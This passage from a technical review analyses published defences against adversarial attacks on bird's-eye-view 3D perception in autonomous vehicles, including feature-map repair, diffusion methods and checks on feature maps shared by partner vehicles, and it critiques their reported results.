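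The second test compared ways of using past frames. A model that used only the corrupted current frame had an IoU of 15.5. Averaging past and current features with attention, as BEVFormer does, raised it to 20.2, and merging them with a recurrent network raised it to 22.3. Predicting the current feature map from past frames alone gave 30.1. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that averaging lets the corruption into the combined features.

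That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the state of the previous frame, which the paper does not specify. If the previous frame was clean, a method that ignores the corrupted current frame has an obvious advantage. There is also some doubt about which model was tested, because the paper attributes 15.53 and 30.11 to LSS here but later reports the same figures for SimpleBEV (a camera model from 2022, unrelated to the 2024 fusion detector of the same name).

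### Accuracy under attack

The main detection results cover BEVFormer and BEVFusion on nuScenes, under attacks that change only the camera images. The C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack searches for a damaging change over 50 to 100 optimisation steps, and in these tests could alter a pixel by up to 16 brightness levels. RESBev was not trained on either C&W attacks or simulated darkness. The scores are NDS, averaged over three strengths.

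| Condition | BEVFormer | With RESBev | With BEVDiffuser | BEVFusion | With RESBev | With BEVDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51.8 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.9 |
| FGSM | 30.1 | 50.2 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 70.8 | 66.7 |
| PGD | 28.2 | 50.2 | 40.9 | 51.1 | 70.7 | 64.9 |
| C&W | 22.8 | 49.9 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 70.8 | 60.9 |
| Simulated darkness | 26.7 | 51.3 | 44.9 | 52.8 | 70.3 | 64.8 |

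On these figures, RESBev almost cancels every attack, including C&W, which was not in its training, and slightly improves clean accuracy. But C&W, like the training attacks, adds faint noise to every pixel, so the result shows only that the defence works against an unseen attack of the same kind.

The undefended BEVFusion did unusually badly in these tests, which makes the gains look larger. Its NDS fell from 70.9 to 52.4 when between one and four of the six cameras failed. In another group's test, described below, BEVFusion lost all six cameras and its mAP fell only from 69.2 to 62.6. Zhu and colleagues found that FGSM with changes of up to 8 brightness levels lowered BEVFusion's NDS by 10 points, while Zhuo and colleagues report a drop of nearly 19 points with changes of at most 4. The two groups optimised different losses, which may explain part of the gap between their FGSM results but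 cannot explain the gap between the camera-failure results, because camera failure involves no optimisation.

### What the prediction contributes

The segmentation results are less favourable to the defence but more informative. The next table gives the IoU for vehicles at each strength. The PGD strengths are changes of up to 1, 2 and 4 brightness levels, and the camera failure strengths are one, two and four dead cameras.

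| Model and condition | Clean | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, PGD | 46.7 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 11.4 |
| BEVFormer with RESBev, PGD | 47.0 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| SimpleBEV, PGD | 55.7 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| SimpleBEV with RESBev, PGD | 55.9 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 32.4 |
| SimpleBEV, camera failure | 55.7 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 11.2 |
| SimpleBEV with RESBev, camera failure | 55.9 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 33.8 |

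With RESBev, the score hardly depends on how badly the images are damaged. SimpleBEV's score even rises slightly as the PGD attack gets stronger, but it recovers only to about 32, far below its clean score of 55.7.

Both patterns make sense if the rebuilt map comes mostly from the prediction, because damage to the current images then matters little and the quality of the prediction limits how accurate the map can be. The ablation study supports this explanation. The table shows the average IoU over the five kinds of corruption used in training.

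| Model | No defence | Prediction alone | Full RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 10.0 | 26.7 | 29.0 |
| SimpleBEV | 15.5 | 30.1 | 32.8 |
| GaussianLSS | 16.1 | 29.2 | 31.6 |
| BEVFormer | 23.4 | 35.5 | 38.8 |

The prediction alone accounts for between 78% and 88% of the improvement. Cross-attention to the current frame adds about 2 to 3 points.

A prediction from one earlier map has limits. The network can predict a parked vehicle from the car's own motion alone, but for a moving vehicle it also needs that vehicle's speed, which a single map may not contain. nuScenes labels two frames a second, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in half a second, so a prediction that left it in its old place would miss it entirely. Compressing 64 cells into one token probably loses detail as well. These limits would reduce SimpleBEV's accuracy the most, because its map was the most accurate to begin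 with.

The camera-failure rows suggest another weakness. When one camera fails, the other five images are unaffected, yet SimpleBEV recovers only to 33.7. Zhuo and colleagues say the gate produces one coefficient per channel. If the same coefficients apply to the whole map, the module cannot use the five good views while excluding the sixth.

### Sudden objects and lasting ones

Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor cannot predict a car that drives into the scene unexpectedly. Such a car can enter the rebuilt map only through cross-attention, which gives more weight to features that match the prediction. A child who steps out from behind a van is a poor match for the empty road that the network predicted. This design therefore has the same difficulty as alarms that are triggered by objects absent from earlier frames.

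RESBev seems to discard few vehicles that have just appeared when the images are clean, since it slightly raises the overall score. It may discard many more under attack, because the gate is then more likely to shut out the current frame. The paper does not test newly appeared objects separately or report separate scores for pedestrians.

A lasting attack causes the opposite problem. If a poster on the road produces a false car in one rebuilt map, the next prediction will include that car, and the next camera image will confirm it. BEVFormer's use of earlier frames did not protect it from patches that stayed fixed on objects throughout a scene. Camouflage could be harder still to counter. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* describes a pattern optimised against the BEV features. The attacker compares the map with and without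 the vehicle to find the cells it affects, then targets them. RESBev's tests include no posters, patches or camouflage.

Zhuo and colleagues did test lasting noise, using LSS. They corrupted every frame of a sequence and fed each rebuilt map into the next prediction for 50 steps. The IoU fell only from 31.5 to 30.8 under PGD and from 30.8 to 30.1 under C&W. This is the best evidence that RESBev does not simply copy a clean earlier frame. After so many steps the original map would be out of date, so the module must be extracting something useful from the attacked images. However, the sequence may have been short. A nuScenes scene has only about 40 labelled frames, too few for 50 steps, and at the cameras' full rate of 12 images a second, 50 steps would cover about four seconds.

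### Whether the attacker knew about the module

Zhuo and colleagues report no attack optimised through RESBev, and they do not say whether the gradients for FGSM, PGD and C&W came from the undefended model or from the complete system. The scores stayed flat when the allowed change quadrupled, which suggests the gradients came from the undefended model. If the attacker had computed them through RESBev, the larger change should have done more damage.

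An attacker who knows the defence could look for noise that matches the prediction and opens the gate, because the module computes the gate from the output of cross-attention, which depends on the current images. The attacker could also spread the attack over several frames, since every error that enters a rebuilt map becomes part of the next prediction.

Another doubt is that training on FGSM and PGD may have taught the module to read the correct vehicle positions from the attack noise, as seems to have happened with some adversarially trained LiDAR detectors. That would fit RESBev's results with LSS, where it scored higher under PGD (31.5) than in the lightest fog (28.5). With SimpleBEV, however, it did worse under PGD than in fog, so the evidence is mixed.

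### Diffusion on feature maps

Diffusion models can also rebuild a feature map, in the same way that they purify point clouds.

*BEVDiffuser* uses diffusion only during training. Its developers at Bosch add noise to the BEV maps of an existing model and train a network to remove it, given the true class and box of every object in the scene. They then use this network to clean each map in five steps, and train a new copy of the model to produce maps like the cleaned ones.

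The method could not run on a car in this form, because it needs the true layout, which is what the car is trying to detect. The layout contains so much of the answer that the network could generate feature maps from the layout and pure noise, without any sensor data. In a small test, BEVFusion's detection head still reached 36.7 mAP on these maps.

On clean data, the method raised BEVFormer's NDS from 51.8 to 53.7 and BEVFusion's from 70.9 to 71.9. The developers also scored real rain and night scenes separately, and BEVFormer's NDS at night rose from 28.4 to 30.4. They did not test the method against attacks. All the attack figures in the table above come from Zhuo and colleagues, who had trained their own module on two of the three attacks.

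Those figures are surprisingly good for a method not designed to resist attacks. They are also hard to reconcile with the original results, since BEVDiffuser added 2 points of NDS in real darkness and 18 in simulated darkness. Zhuo and colleagues may have included corrupted images when they trained the models for comparison. The results under attack may also be good because BEVDiffuser produces a newly trained network, and noise computed on the original BEVFormer would do less harm to a network with different parameters.

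*DiffBEV* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) runs the diffusion model in the car, where it refines a noisy BEV map, guided by features from the camera model's own depth estimates. Cross-attention then merges the result with the original map. The original map is the query and the diffusion output supplies the content, the reverse of RESBev. Under attack, the corrupted map would therefore control what the module retrieves. On ordinary data, DiffBEV raised LSS's mean IoU over all classes of road and object from 19.7 to 25.9, and BEVDet's NDS from 38.7 to 39.8. Zou and colleagues did not test it against attacks, simulated weather or simulated sensor faults.

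Zhuo and colleagues tested DiffBEV, and it performed better than they suggest in their summary. DiffBEV normally builds on LSS, so the closest comparison is RESBev on LSS. RESBev had a higher IoU under PGD (31.5 compared with 28.1) and C&W (30.8 compared with 29.8). DiffBEV scored higher in six of the seven weather and sensor tests, including simulated darkness (30.1 compared with 28.4). It also started from a higher clean score (38.9 compared with 33.3).

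*BEV-Denoise* (Choi, An and Min, 2026) reports less success with DiffBEV. Choi and colleagues rebuilt it without its depth loss, which may have weakened it, and added it to four models. Mean IoU rose by 0.5 points on one of them and fell on the other three. Their own method, which estimates the noise in a BEV map and subtracts it in a single pass, worked well for roads and lane dividers. When they applied it to moving objects too, the IoU for vehicles fell from 30.9 to 27.3 and for pedestrians from 9.4 to 6.1. A network can learn to complete roads because their shapes are regular, but pedestrians can stand anywhere. Choi and colleagues did not test any attacks, but any method that restores a map from learned patterns could lose pedestrians in the same way.

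Diffusion can also fill in for a missing sensor. *DifFUSER* (Le, Shi and colleagues, 2024) randomly deleted camera or LiDAR features while training a fusion model, so that the model learned to generate replacements. With one sensor missing, it marked roads and crossings more accurately than a model built for the remaining sensor alone. A missing sensor is easier to handle than an attacked one, because the system usually knows which data to ignore. *Robust Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection via Detachable Latent Diffusion* (Qu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) presents RSDNet, a LiDAR detector that is trained on several types and levels of noise in its features and then detects objects in a single step. Its developers claim robustness to multiple perturbations but don't name an attack.

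### The Post Fusion Stabilizer

The Post Fusion Stabilizer (PFS) repairs the fused BEV map without diffusion or earlier frames. In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) freeze the whole detector and train three small blocks in front of its detection head.

The first block rescales each channel to correct changes that affect the whole map, such as poor light. The second gives every cell a reliability score between 0 and 1. The third uses these scores to find damaged areas and computes a correction $\Delta F$ for them:

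$$\tilde F = F_{\text{shift}} + G \odot \Delta F .$$

Here $F_{\text{shift}}$ is the output of the first block, and $G$ is a gate with a separate value for each cell, so PFS can repair one part of the map and leave the rest unchanged. Because the gate starts training almost closed, at 0.018, the module changes almost nothing at first.

Dong and colleagues tested with eight simulated sensor faults, with simulated fog, snow and sunlight, and on 200 frames from their own vehicle. The table gives BEVFusion's mAP.

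| Condition | BEVFusion | With PFS |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| Low light | 58.8 | 63.2 |
| All six cameras off | 62.6 | 63.8 |
| LiDAR reduced to 8 beams | 12.1 | 17.5 |
| Fog | 54.1 | 67.9 |
| Own vehicle, day | 32.9 | 35.3 |
| Own vehicle, night | 24.1 | 29.2 |

(The paper's NDS figures look less reliable. It gives the ordinary BEVFusion a clean NDS of 59.7, although the published model scores 71.4, so a reported jump to 71.2 with PFS probably reflects a difference in how the researchers measured the two.)

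The gains at night are useful and come from real recordings. In the 8-beam test, PFS recovers less than a tenth of the loss because it uses only the current frame, which lacks most of the information about distances. Dong and colleagues plan to add earlier frames.

They tested no attacks, and the reliability scores could be misleading under LiDAR spoofing. In training, the correct score for a cell is the number of LiDAR points left after the fault divided by the number before it, capped at 1. A cell that loses points gets a low score, but any cell that gains points or was empty before gets a 1, so the points of a false car would count as fully reliable.

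### Weather and attacks as tests

Zhuo and colleagues adapted their test procedure from the benchmark in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which covers natural faults and deliberately excludes attacks. They added FGSM, PGD and C&W as three more kinds of "corruption". Testing a defended system on images made before the defence was added is fair for fog, which does not change in response to a defence, but it does not account for an attacker who can adapt.

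*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes adversarial changes as meaningless noise in individual pixels, and fog or blur as structured changes across the whole image that shift its features in a consistent direction. A block like the first one in PFS can undo a consistent shift, but it is much less able to correct the features when the attacker chooses a new direction for every frame.

Results for image classifiers suggest that robustness to image corruption and robustness to attack are only loosely related. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that as researchers narrowed a network's internal features step by step, accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in line with accuracy on clean images. Accuracy under attack was low at every width. Among 3D detectors, Zhu and colleagues found that BEVFormer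 kept an mAP of 16.5 under moderately strong random noise, compared with 6.3 under the much fainter PGD noise described earlier.

Of the methods in this section, only RESBev has attack results from its own developers.

| Method | Uses earlier frames | Tested on attacks | Tested on weather and sensor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESBev | Yes | FGSM, PGD and C&W, none reported as computed through the module | Simulated weather, noise and camera faults |
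| BEVDiffuser | Only if the model itself does | Only by Zhuo and colleagues | Real rain and night scenes; simulated faults by Zhuo and colleagues |
| DiffBEV | Only if the model itself does | Only by Zhuo and colleagues | Only by Zhuo and colleagues |
| BEV-Denoise | Only if the model itself does | No | No |
| DifFUSER | Yes, for detection: it adds data from the previous nine frames to the point cloud | No | A missing camera or LiDAR |
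| Post Fusion Stabilizer | Only if the model itself does | No | Eight simulated sensor faults, simulated weather, 200 real frames |

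## Checking feature maps received from other vehicles

A car cannot detect a cyclist hidden behind a parked lorry, however good its detection network is. In collaborative perception, nearby cars and roadside units exchange data by radio so that each can detect objects that only the others can see. Raw point clouds use a lot of bandwidth, and bounding boxes leave out most of the detail, so most systems exchange feature maps. The receiving car aligns each map with its own position, fuses it with its own BEV features and passes the result to its detection head.

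When vehicles share feature maps, a malicious partner can change the numbers in its map before sending it, without touching any sensor. Vehicles usually need the same network to exchange features, so the attacker has a white-box copy. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *GCP* that checking the sender's identity does not help when the attacker is a participant with valid credentials.

*CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of malicious partners on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset with five cars and a roadside unit. One malicious partner lowered average precision (at an IoU of 0.5, as in all the scores below) from 79.9 to 25.2. Two malicious partners using larger perturbations lowered it to 1.3. In the *GCP* tests, a car using only its own sensors scored 64.1 on this dataset, so sharing without a defence can be far worse than not sharing.

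A feature-level defence here selects which partner vehicles' feature maps to use and does not repair the car's own. Unlike a defence for a lone car, it can check the maps against an independent reference, the car's own sensor data, which a malicious partner cannot alter. If in doubt, the car can ignore its partners and use only its own data. A defence is therefore useful on V2X-Sim only if it keeps the score above what the car achieves alone, which is about 64.

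### Searching for partners that agree

ROBOSAC (2023) picks a random group of partners, fuses their feature maps with the car's own, and compares the boxes detected from the fused map with those the car detects alone. If the two sets agree, it accepts the group. Otherwise, it draws another. If $m$ of $n$ partners are malicious, only one of the $\binom{n}{m}$ possible groups of size $n-m$ has no malicious members, so finding it takes about $\binom{n}{m}$ draws on average. With two malicious partners out of five, that is 10 draws, and *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured an average of 10.4. With four out of 20, it would be 4,845. ROBOSAC also needs an estimate of how many partners are malicious.

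CP-uniGuard does not need that estimate. It splits the partners into two halves and tests each one. It accepts a half that agrees with the car's own output and keeps splitting one that does not, until it has isolated the malicious partners. This takes at most

$$2m\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + (n-m)$$

checks, or 56 in the example with 20 partners. With only five partners it saves little on average (6.7 checks compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC), but it never needed more than 8, while ROBOSAC sometimes needed as many as 46.

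To measure agreement, CP-uniGuard matches each box that the car detects alone to a box in the fused output and computes

$$\ell = \frac{\max(p - p', 0) + \phi\,(1 - \text{IoU})}{1 + \phi},$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the confidences of the car's own box and the fused one, and $\phi$ sets how much the position counts. The agreement score is 1 minus the average of $\ell$ over the car's own boxes. An extra box in the fused output therefore costs nothing. That is necessary, since extra boxes are what a partner is supposed to contribute, but an attacker who added one false car without disturbing the other boxes would pass. The attacks in these tests tried to do as much damage as possible, which is easier to notice.

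CP-uniGuard also worked on DAIR-V2X, a dataset of real recordings from vehicles and roadside sensors. A PGD attack lowered average precision from 59.4 to 36.6, and CP-uniGuard raised it to 58.3, compared with 50.2 for adversarial training and 42.2 for ROBOSAC. On V2X-Sim, a model trained on PGD attacks scored 75.6 against PGD but only 43.2 against C&W. CP-uniGuard scored just over 80 against both, probably because its comparison of outputs depends little on how the attacker computed the noise.

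### Testing each partner separately

MADE (2024) checks each partner separately, using two tests. One compares the boxes the car detects with and without the partner's feature map. The other takes the change that the partner's map makes to the features and passes it through an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and restore its input. Poor restoration suggests an attack. MADE sets its detection thresholds using data from honest partners.

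CP-Guard+ subtracts the partner's aligned feature map from the car's own and passes the difference to a classifier, which labels the partner honest or malicious. The check does not compute any bounding boxes. Subtraction removes much of the background that both cars observe. The classifier caught 97.4% of malicious maps when given the difference, compared with 62.0% when given the two maps side by side.

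Unlike MADE, this classifier must be trained on examples of attacks. With the smallest changes tested, it caught at least 98.9% of maps altered by three iterative attacks, including PGD, but only 56.8% of those altered by FGSM. When Hu and colleagues left FGSM out of the training data, its detection rate for FGSM fell to 28.6%. These misses may matter less than they seem to, because a weaker attack also does less damage.

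The classifier wrongly rejected about one benign map in 1,000. With each such error, the car loses only one partner's map for a single frame. The same rate would be poor for an alarm that makes the car brake.

### Areas the car cannot check

The car cannot use its own sensors to check reports about areas hidden from it, which are the areas that sharing is meant to cover. If a partner reports a cyclist behind a lorry, the car cannot tell whether the partner is honest or malicious. A check strict enough to reject a false cyclist there would also reject a real one. Another honest partner with a view of the same area could confirm or contradict the report, but there may not be one.

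Tao and colleagues designed an attack that concentrates modest errors in areas the victim car covers poorly. Their defence, GCP, weights each disagreement by the car's confidence in that part of the ground grid, so disagreements about areas it sees clearly count most. For boxes that the car detects weakly or not at all, GCP also checks consistency over time by tracing them back through earlier frames. A network trained on ordinary traffic then reconstructs each object's path, and GCP treats a poor reconstruction or a missing path as evidence against the partner.

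GCP then compares the partner's combined score with scores from honest partners:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of honest scores at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of honest scores}} .$$

If none of 99 honest scores is as high, $\hat p$ is 0.01. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the cut-off for $\hat p$ to limit the share of honest partners among those that GCP rejects.

The table gives average precision on V2X-Sim. The first column shows the average over three attacks in the *CP-Guard+* tests, and the other columns show results from the *GCP* tests. In the last column, three partners are malicious instead of two, and half of all messages are false instead of a quarter.

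| | One malicious partner | PGD | Blind-area attack | Stronger blind-area attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.9 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Car's own sensors only | | 64.1 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| No defence | 25.2 | 36.7 | 54.8 | 35.6 |
| ROBOSAC | 62.2 | 73.3 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| MADE | 65.3 | 77.1 | 64.0 | 51.9 |
| CP-Guard+ | 71.9 | | | |
| GCP | | 77.5 | 76.6 | 70.2 |

Under the stronger blind-area attack, ROBOSAC and MADE left the car worse off than if it had ignored its partners. GCP needed both its parts against the ordinary blind-area attack, scoring 69.2 without the check over time and 66.0 with only that check. However, the attack's false objects were not designed to move plausibly. A false car on a smooth path would be a harder test. Hu and colleagues also list coordinated false objects in the blind spot as a weakness of CP-uniGuard.

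Scores from different papers are not comparable. Under PGD on V2X-Sim, ROBOSAC scored 62.1 in *CP-Guard+*, 73.3 in *GCP* and 77.9 in *CP-uniGuard*, but the three papers used different attack settings.

### When the car's own map may be false

If someone spoofs the car's own LiDAR, these checks have a false reference and may reject honest partners. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, drop the assumption that the car itself is honest. Their method, pseudo-random Bayesian inference (PRBI), compares the current output with the last output it accepted. Their similarity is

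$$J = \frac{M}{D_t + D_{t-1} - M},$$

where $D_t$ and $D_{t-1}$ are the numbers of boxes in the two frames and $M$ is the number that match. It was around 0.8 in normal driving and rarely above 0.3 under attack, so PRBI suspects an attack when it falls below 0.35.

PRBI then splits all the vehicles, including the car itself, into two groups, fuses each group's maps and compares both results with the earlier output. It records how often each vehicle is in a group that passes this comparison. In a random split, each attacker is equally likely to land in either group, so a given group is free of all $k$ attackers with probability about $2^{-k}$. If a share $\eta$ of the recorded results are passes, the number of attackers is roughly $\log_2(1/\eta)$, so a share of one quarter would suggest two attackers. In the next frame, PRBI puts that many of the most suspicious vehicles in one group and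 the rest in the other, and repeats this until the estimate settles.

With five vehicles, PRBI needed 2.5 checks per frame on average and identified every attacker within about two to four frames. Identification takes about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20 (50 seconds at ten frames a second). Until every attacker has been identified, the car uses feature maps only from vehicles that have passed a check.

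When two of the five vehicles were malicious, the PGD attack lowered average precision from 80.7 to 17.0. The PRBI defence raised it to 68.9, compared with 56.4 for a single car in the same test. Across three attacks, PRBI recovered 79% to 87% of the lost precision.

The similarity measure is too coarse to catch an attack on a single object. If ten real cars stay in view and the attacker adds one false car, $J$ is 10/11, or 0.91. With 18 false cars, $J$ would still be above 0.35. One false car straight ahead could make the victim brake hard, although Yu and colleagues argue that an attack that leaves the output similar has not seriously affected perception. PRBI also assumes that the first frame is correct.

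The next table compares the number of checks each defence makes when there are five vehicles or partners. The speeds come from the *CP-Guard+* and *GCP* tests, which used the same type of graphics card.

| Method | Main reference | Checks per frame | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | Car's own boxes | 7.1 on average, up to 46 | 21 to 27 |
| CP-uniGuard | Car's own boxes | 6.7 on average, up to 8 | |
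| MADE | Car's own boxes and features | One per partner | 56 to 57 |
| CP-Guard+ | Car's own features | One per partner, without computing boxes | 70 |
| GCP | Car's own boxes and earlier frames | One per partner | 39 |
| PRBI | Last accepted output | 2.5 on average, up to 8 | |

*CP-uniGuard* reports much longer times, about 1.7 seconds per group check for its own method and 1.6 for ROBOSAC with five vehicles. The ROBOSAC figure is hard to reconcile with 21 frames a second.

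### Small shifts of visible cars

An attacker can also exploit the area the victim sees well. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a realistic scenario attack in which a malicious partner shifts the apparent position of a nearby car by at most half a metre per frame. Over several frames, these shifts can cause the victim's tracking and prediction software to infer a false lane change or miss a real one.

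In a driving simulator, the attack caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 scenarios and raised the risk of collision in 4 of another 10. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. A slightly shifted box still overlaps the real one, so checks that compare boxes accept it as a match.

Checks that compare whole feature maps miss the attack because it changes less than 0.3% of about 140,000 cells. LUCIA, for instance, gives each partner a trust score based on the distance between feature maps, then reduces the influence of partners with low scores. The attack lowered the average score only from 0.509 to 0.494.

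Zhang and colleagues propose PoseGuard, which checks individual objects. It selects those that could affect the car's path and compares each fused box with the one from the car's own sensors. If the two boxes differ, it compares the vehicles' features inside that box alone. PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. It does not correct the shifted box, so the car still has to decide which position to use.

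They also argue that attacks in blind spots matter less because hidden objects tend to be far away. In their example, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. But a child hidden behind a parked van may be only a few metres away, and sharing is most valuable in such cases.

### Blaming an honest car

Trust poisoning makes a defence reject an honest partner. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a physical object that LiDAR detectors recognise from some directions but not from others. One honest car misses the object while the others report it, so the defence rejects that car for disagreeing. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the detector and the defence to design the object, but does not need to hack a car or send a false message.

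The attack made defences flag or suppress the targeted car in up to 88% of scenarios and lowered average precision by up to 6 points. In scenes selected to favour the attacker, the loss reached 13 points. Liu and colleagues also recorded full-size prototypes with a real LiDAR and confirmed the effect on the sensor. The vehicles and objects were stationary, so this did not test the whole attack in traffic.

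The countermeasure, TrustReflect, has each car run the defence's test on its own perception and mark any doubtful region before sharing its data. The other cars leave that region out when they calculate trust. This reduced the attack's success rate by between 35% and 100% without retraining. A malicious car cannot use the mark to protect false data, because the receivers also leave marked data out of the fused map. However, this discards honest data from those regions too.

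A more sensitive check detects small shifts better, but is also more likely to wrongly flag a car whose data differ only because of its viewpoint. Liu and colleagues found this problem both in defences that compare boxes and in those that compare features. They did not test PoseGuard, which compares single objects closely and so could be especially likely to flag the wrong car.

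## Defences tested side by side and against informed attackers

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own defence on a model and an attack they chose, so a good score may reflect a strong defence or an easy test. A few experiments compare defences against the same attack on the same model. Even fewer test a defence against an attacker who knows about it, and several defences that had scored well did poorly in those tests.

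### Simple filters against a camouflaged car

BEVCA is a camouflage pattern for a whole vehicle. Its designers optimised it against BEVFormer-base, a large version of BEVFormer. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* tests that model with three simple filters, each at three strengths. The table gives the average precision for one type of car in a driving simulator. A larger σ means a stronger blur, and a lower JPEG quality means heavier compression.

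| Defence | Strength | Clean | Under attack | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.618 | 0.191 | 31% |
| Smoothing the BEV features | σ = 0.5 | 0.616 | 0.189 | 31% |
| | σ = 1 | 0.594 | 0.175 | 29% |
| | σ = 2 | 0.482 | 0.121 | 25% |
| Smoothing the images | σ = 0.5 | 0.617 | 0.171 | 28% |
| | σ = 1 | 0.614 | 0.165 | 27% |
| | σ = 2 | 0.612 | 0.283 | 46% |
| JPEG compression | quality 75 | 0.615 | 0.150 | 24% |
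| | quality 50 | 0.620 | 0.136 | 22% |
| | quality 25 | 0.620 | 0.113 | 18% |

In eight of the nine settings, the model did worse under attack with the filter than without it. Only the strongest image smoothing helped, and it still left the attacked score below half the clean value. It barely lowered the score on clean data, but the test covered only cars, and the same blur could do more harm to the detection of distant pedestrians. The paper evaluates each filter by the gap between the clean and attacked scores. The strongest feature smoothing lowered both scores, but it looks useful by this measure because the clean score fell more, which narrowed the gap from 0.427 to 0.361.

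Feature smoothing probably failed because it changes the features in the same direction as the attack. The attack's designers optimised its pattern to make the BEV features around the car resemble those of the same scene without the car. Smoothing mixes in features from the surrounding road, which weakens the car's features further. JPEG compression failed because the designers had penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which produced fairly large patches that compression leaves intact. Compression may also remove fine details that still revealed the car, which would explain why heavier compression helped the attack.

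These results don't show how well a trained feature module would work. A Gaussian blur has fixed weights and treats car and road alike, and the detection head was not trained on blurred features, which may be why the strongest setting lowered the clean score by 22%. Tu and colleagues got much better results with non-local means blocks trained together with the detector, although their attack used an object on the vehicle's roof and the blocks filtered image features.

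Feature-level defences may not work against camouflage. The target car takes up only about 3% of the BEV map, so its cells contribute little to a training loss averaged over the whole map. Camouflage is present in every frame, so RESBev's use of an earlier map may not help. The published tests of BFDM, RESBev and the Post Fusion Stabilizer include no camouflage.

Retraining worked far better than the filters. The designers fine-tuned eight models on 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car, and BEVFormer-base recovered to 0.615, almost exactly its clean score. The smallest BEVFormer rose only from 0.381 to 0.416, compared with a clean score of 0.514. LSS, which marks the vehicle on the ground grid, reached an IoU of 0.614, well above its clean score of 0.509, so some of the gain must come from extra training on simulated images of this car. The test also used the same pattern as the training.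 As with AdvRoad's posters, a new pattern optimised against the retrained models would probably do more damage.

The researchers tested these defences only in simulation. They also printed the pattern and stuck it on a full-size Audi, where it hid the car from four undefended models in 42% to 64% of cases.

### Six defences against an object that fools both sensors

MSF-ADV, the attack that reshapes a traffic cone to hide it from both camera and LiDAR, is a harder test for filters because the cone is a real surface. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested Baidu Apollo's detectors with four input transformations and no retraining: fewer brightness levels, median smoothing, JPEG compression and an autoencoder that reconstructs the input. They counted an attack as successful only if both the camera and the LiDAR missed the cone.

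For some transformations, a mild setting lowered the attack's success rate, probably by disturbing the carefully chosen shape. Stronger settings eventually raised it again because the detectors then missed ordinary cones as well. Median smoothing did best, lowering the success rate to 66% without making the detectors miss more ordinary cones.

Apollo's developers had not released their training data, so Cao and colleagues could retrain only a substitute camera detector, YOLOv3. Adding adversarial objects made in advance to its training data lowered the attack's success rate to 69%. Full adversarial training, which generates new attacks as the model learns, left the success rate at 95% after 900 epochs.

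The likely cause is that they allowed only two PGD steps for each attack, too few to turn an ordinary cone into an effective adversarial one. More steps would have taken a lot of computation, since each one meant rendering the object for both sensors and running two detectors. Tu and colleagues instead kept updating a single object throughout training and got much better protection, though with a different detector.

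These 2021 results come from systems that combine finished detections by fixed rules, so they provide little evidence of how the same defences would work in a model that fuses BEV features.

### A 2025 comparison on camera models

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared a wider range of defences, though on simpler tasks than 3D detection. They tested Supercombo, the camera network in the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, on estimating the distance to the car ahead, and YOLOv8, a widely used 2D detector, on finding stop signs.

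The next table shows the average distance error in metres under Auto-PGD. The attack changed only the part of the image that contains the car ahead. A positive error means the network placed the car too far away, which is the dangerous direction.

| Defence | Car at 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Median smoothing | 25.6 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
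| Fewer brightness levels | 28.9 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.0 | −0.2 | −11.6 | −21.3 |
| Diffusion purification | 5.0 | −1.1 | −3.9 | −3.8 |
| Adversarial training on four attacks | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

The random transformations are probably a worse defence than diffusion at close range, where the attack did most damage, even though their results there look as good. When Chen and colleagues replaced the attack with weak random noise, which alone caused an error of only 0.3 metres at close range, the transformations gave errors of 4.5, −0.2, −11.4 and −24.2 metres, from the nearest range to the farthest. These are almost the same as under Auto-PGD, so nearly all the error comes from the defence. Near cars appear too far away and distant ones too close, as they would if the network could barely detect the car and output a middling distance every time.

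Diffusion had a milder version of the same problem, with errors of up to −5.3 metres under weak noise, and it took one to two seconds per image. Adversarial training gave the most consistent results of the defences in the table. It was also better than diffusion against CAP-Attack, which updates a patch on the car ahead in every frame. The error at close range was 4.9 metres with adversarial training, compared with 8.4 with diffusion and 29.6 with no defence.

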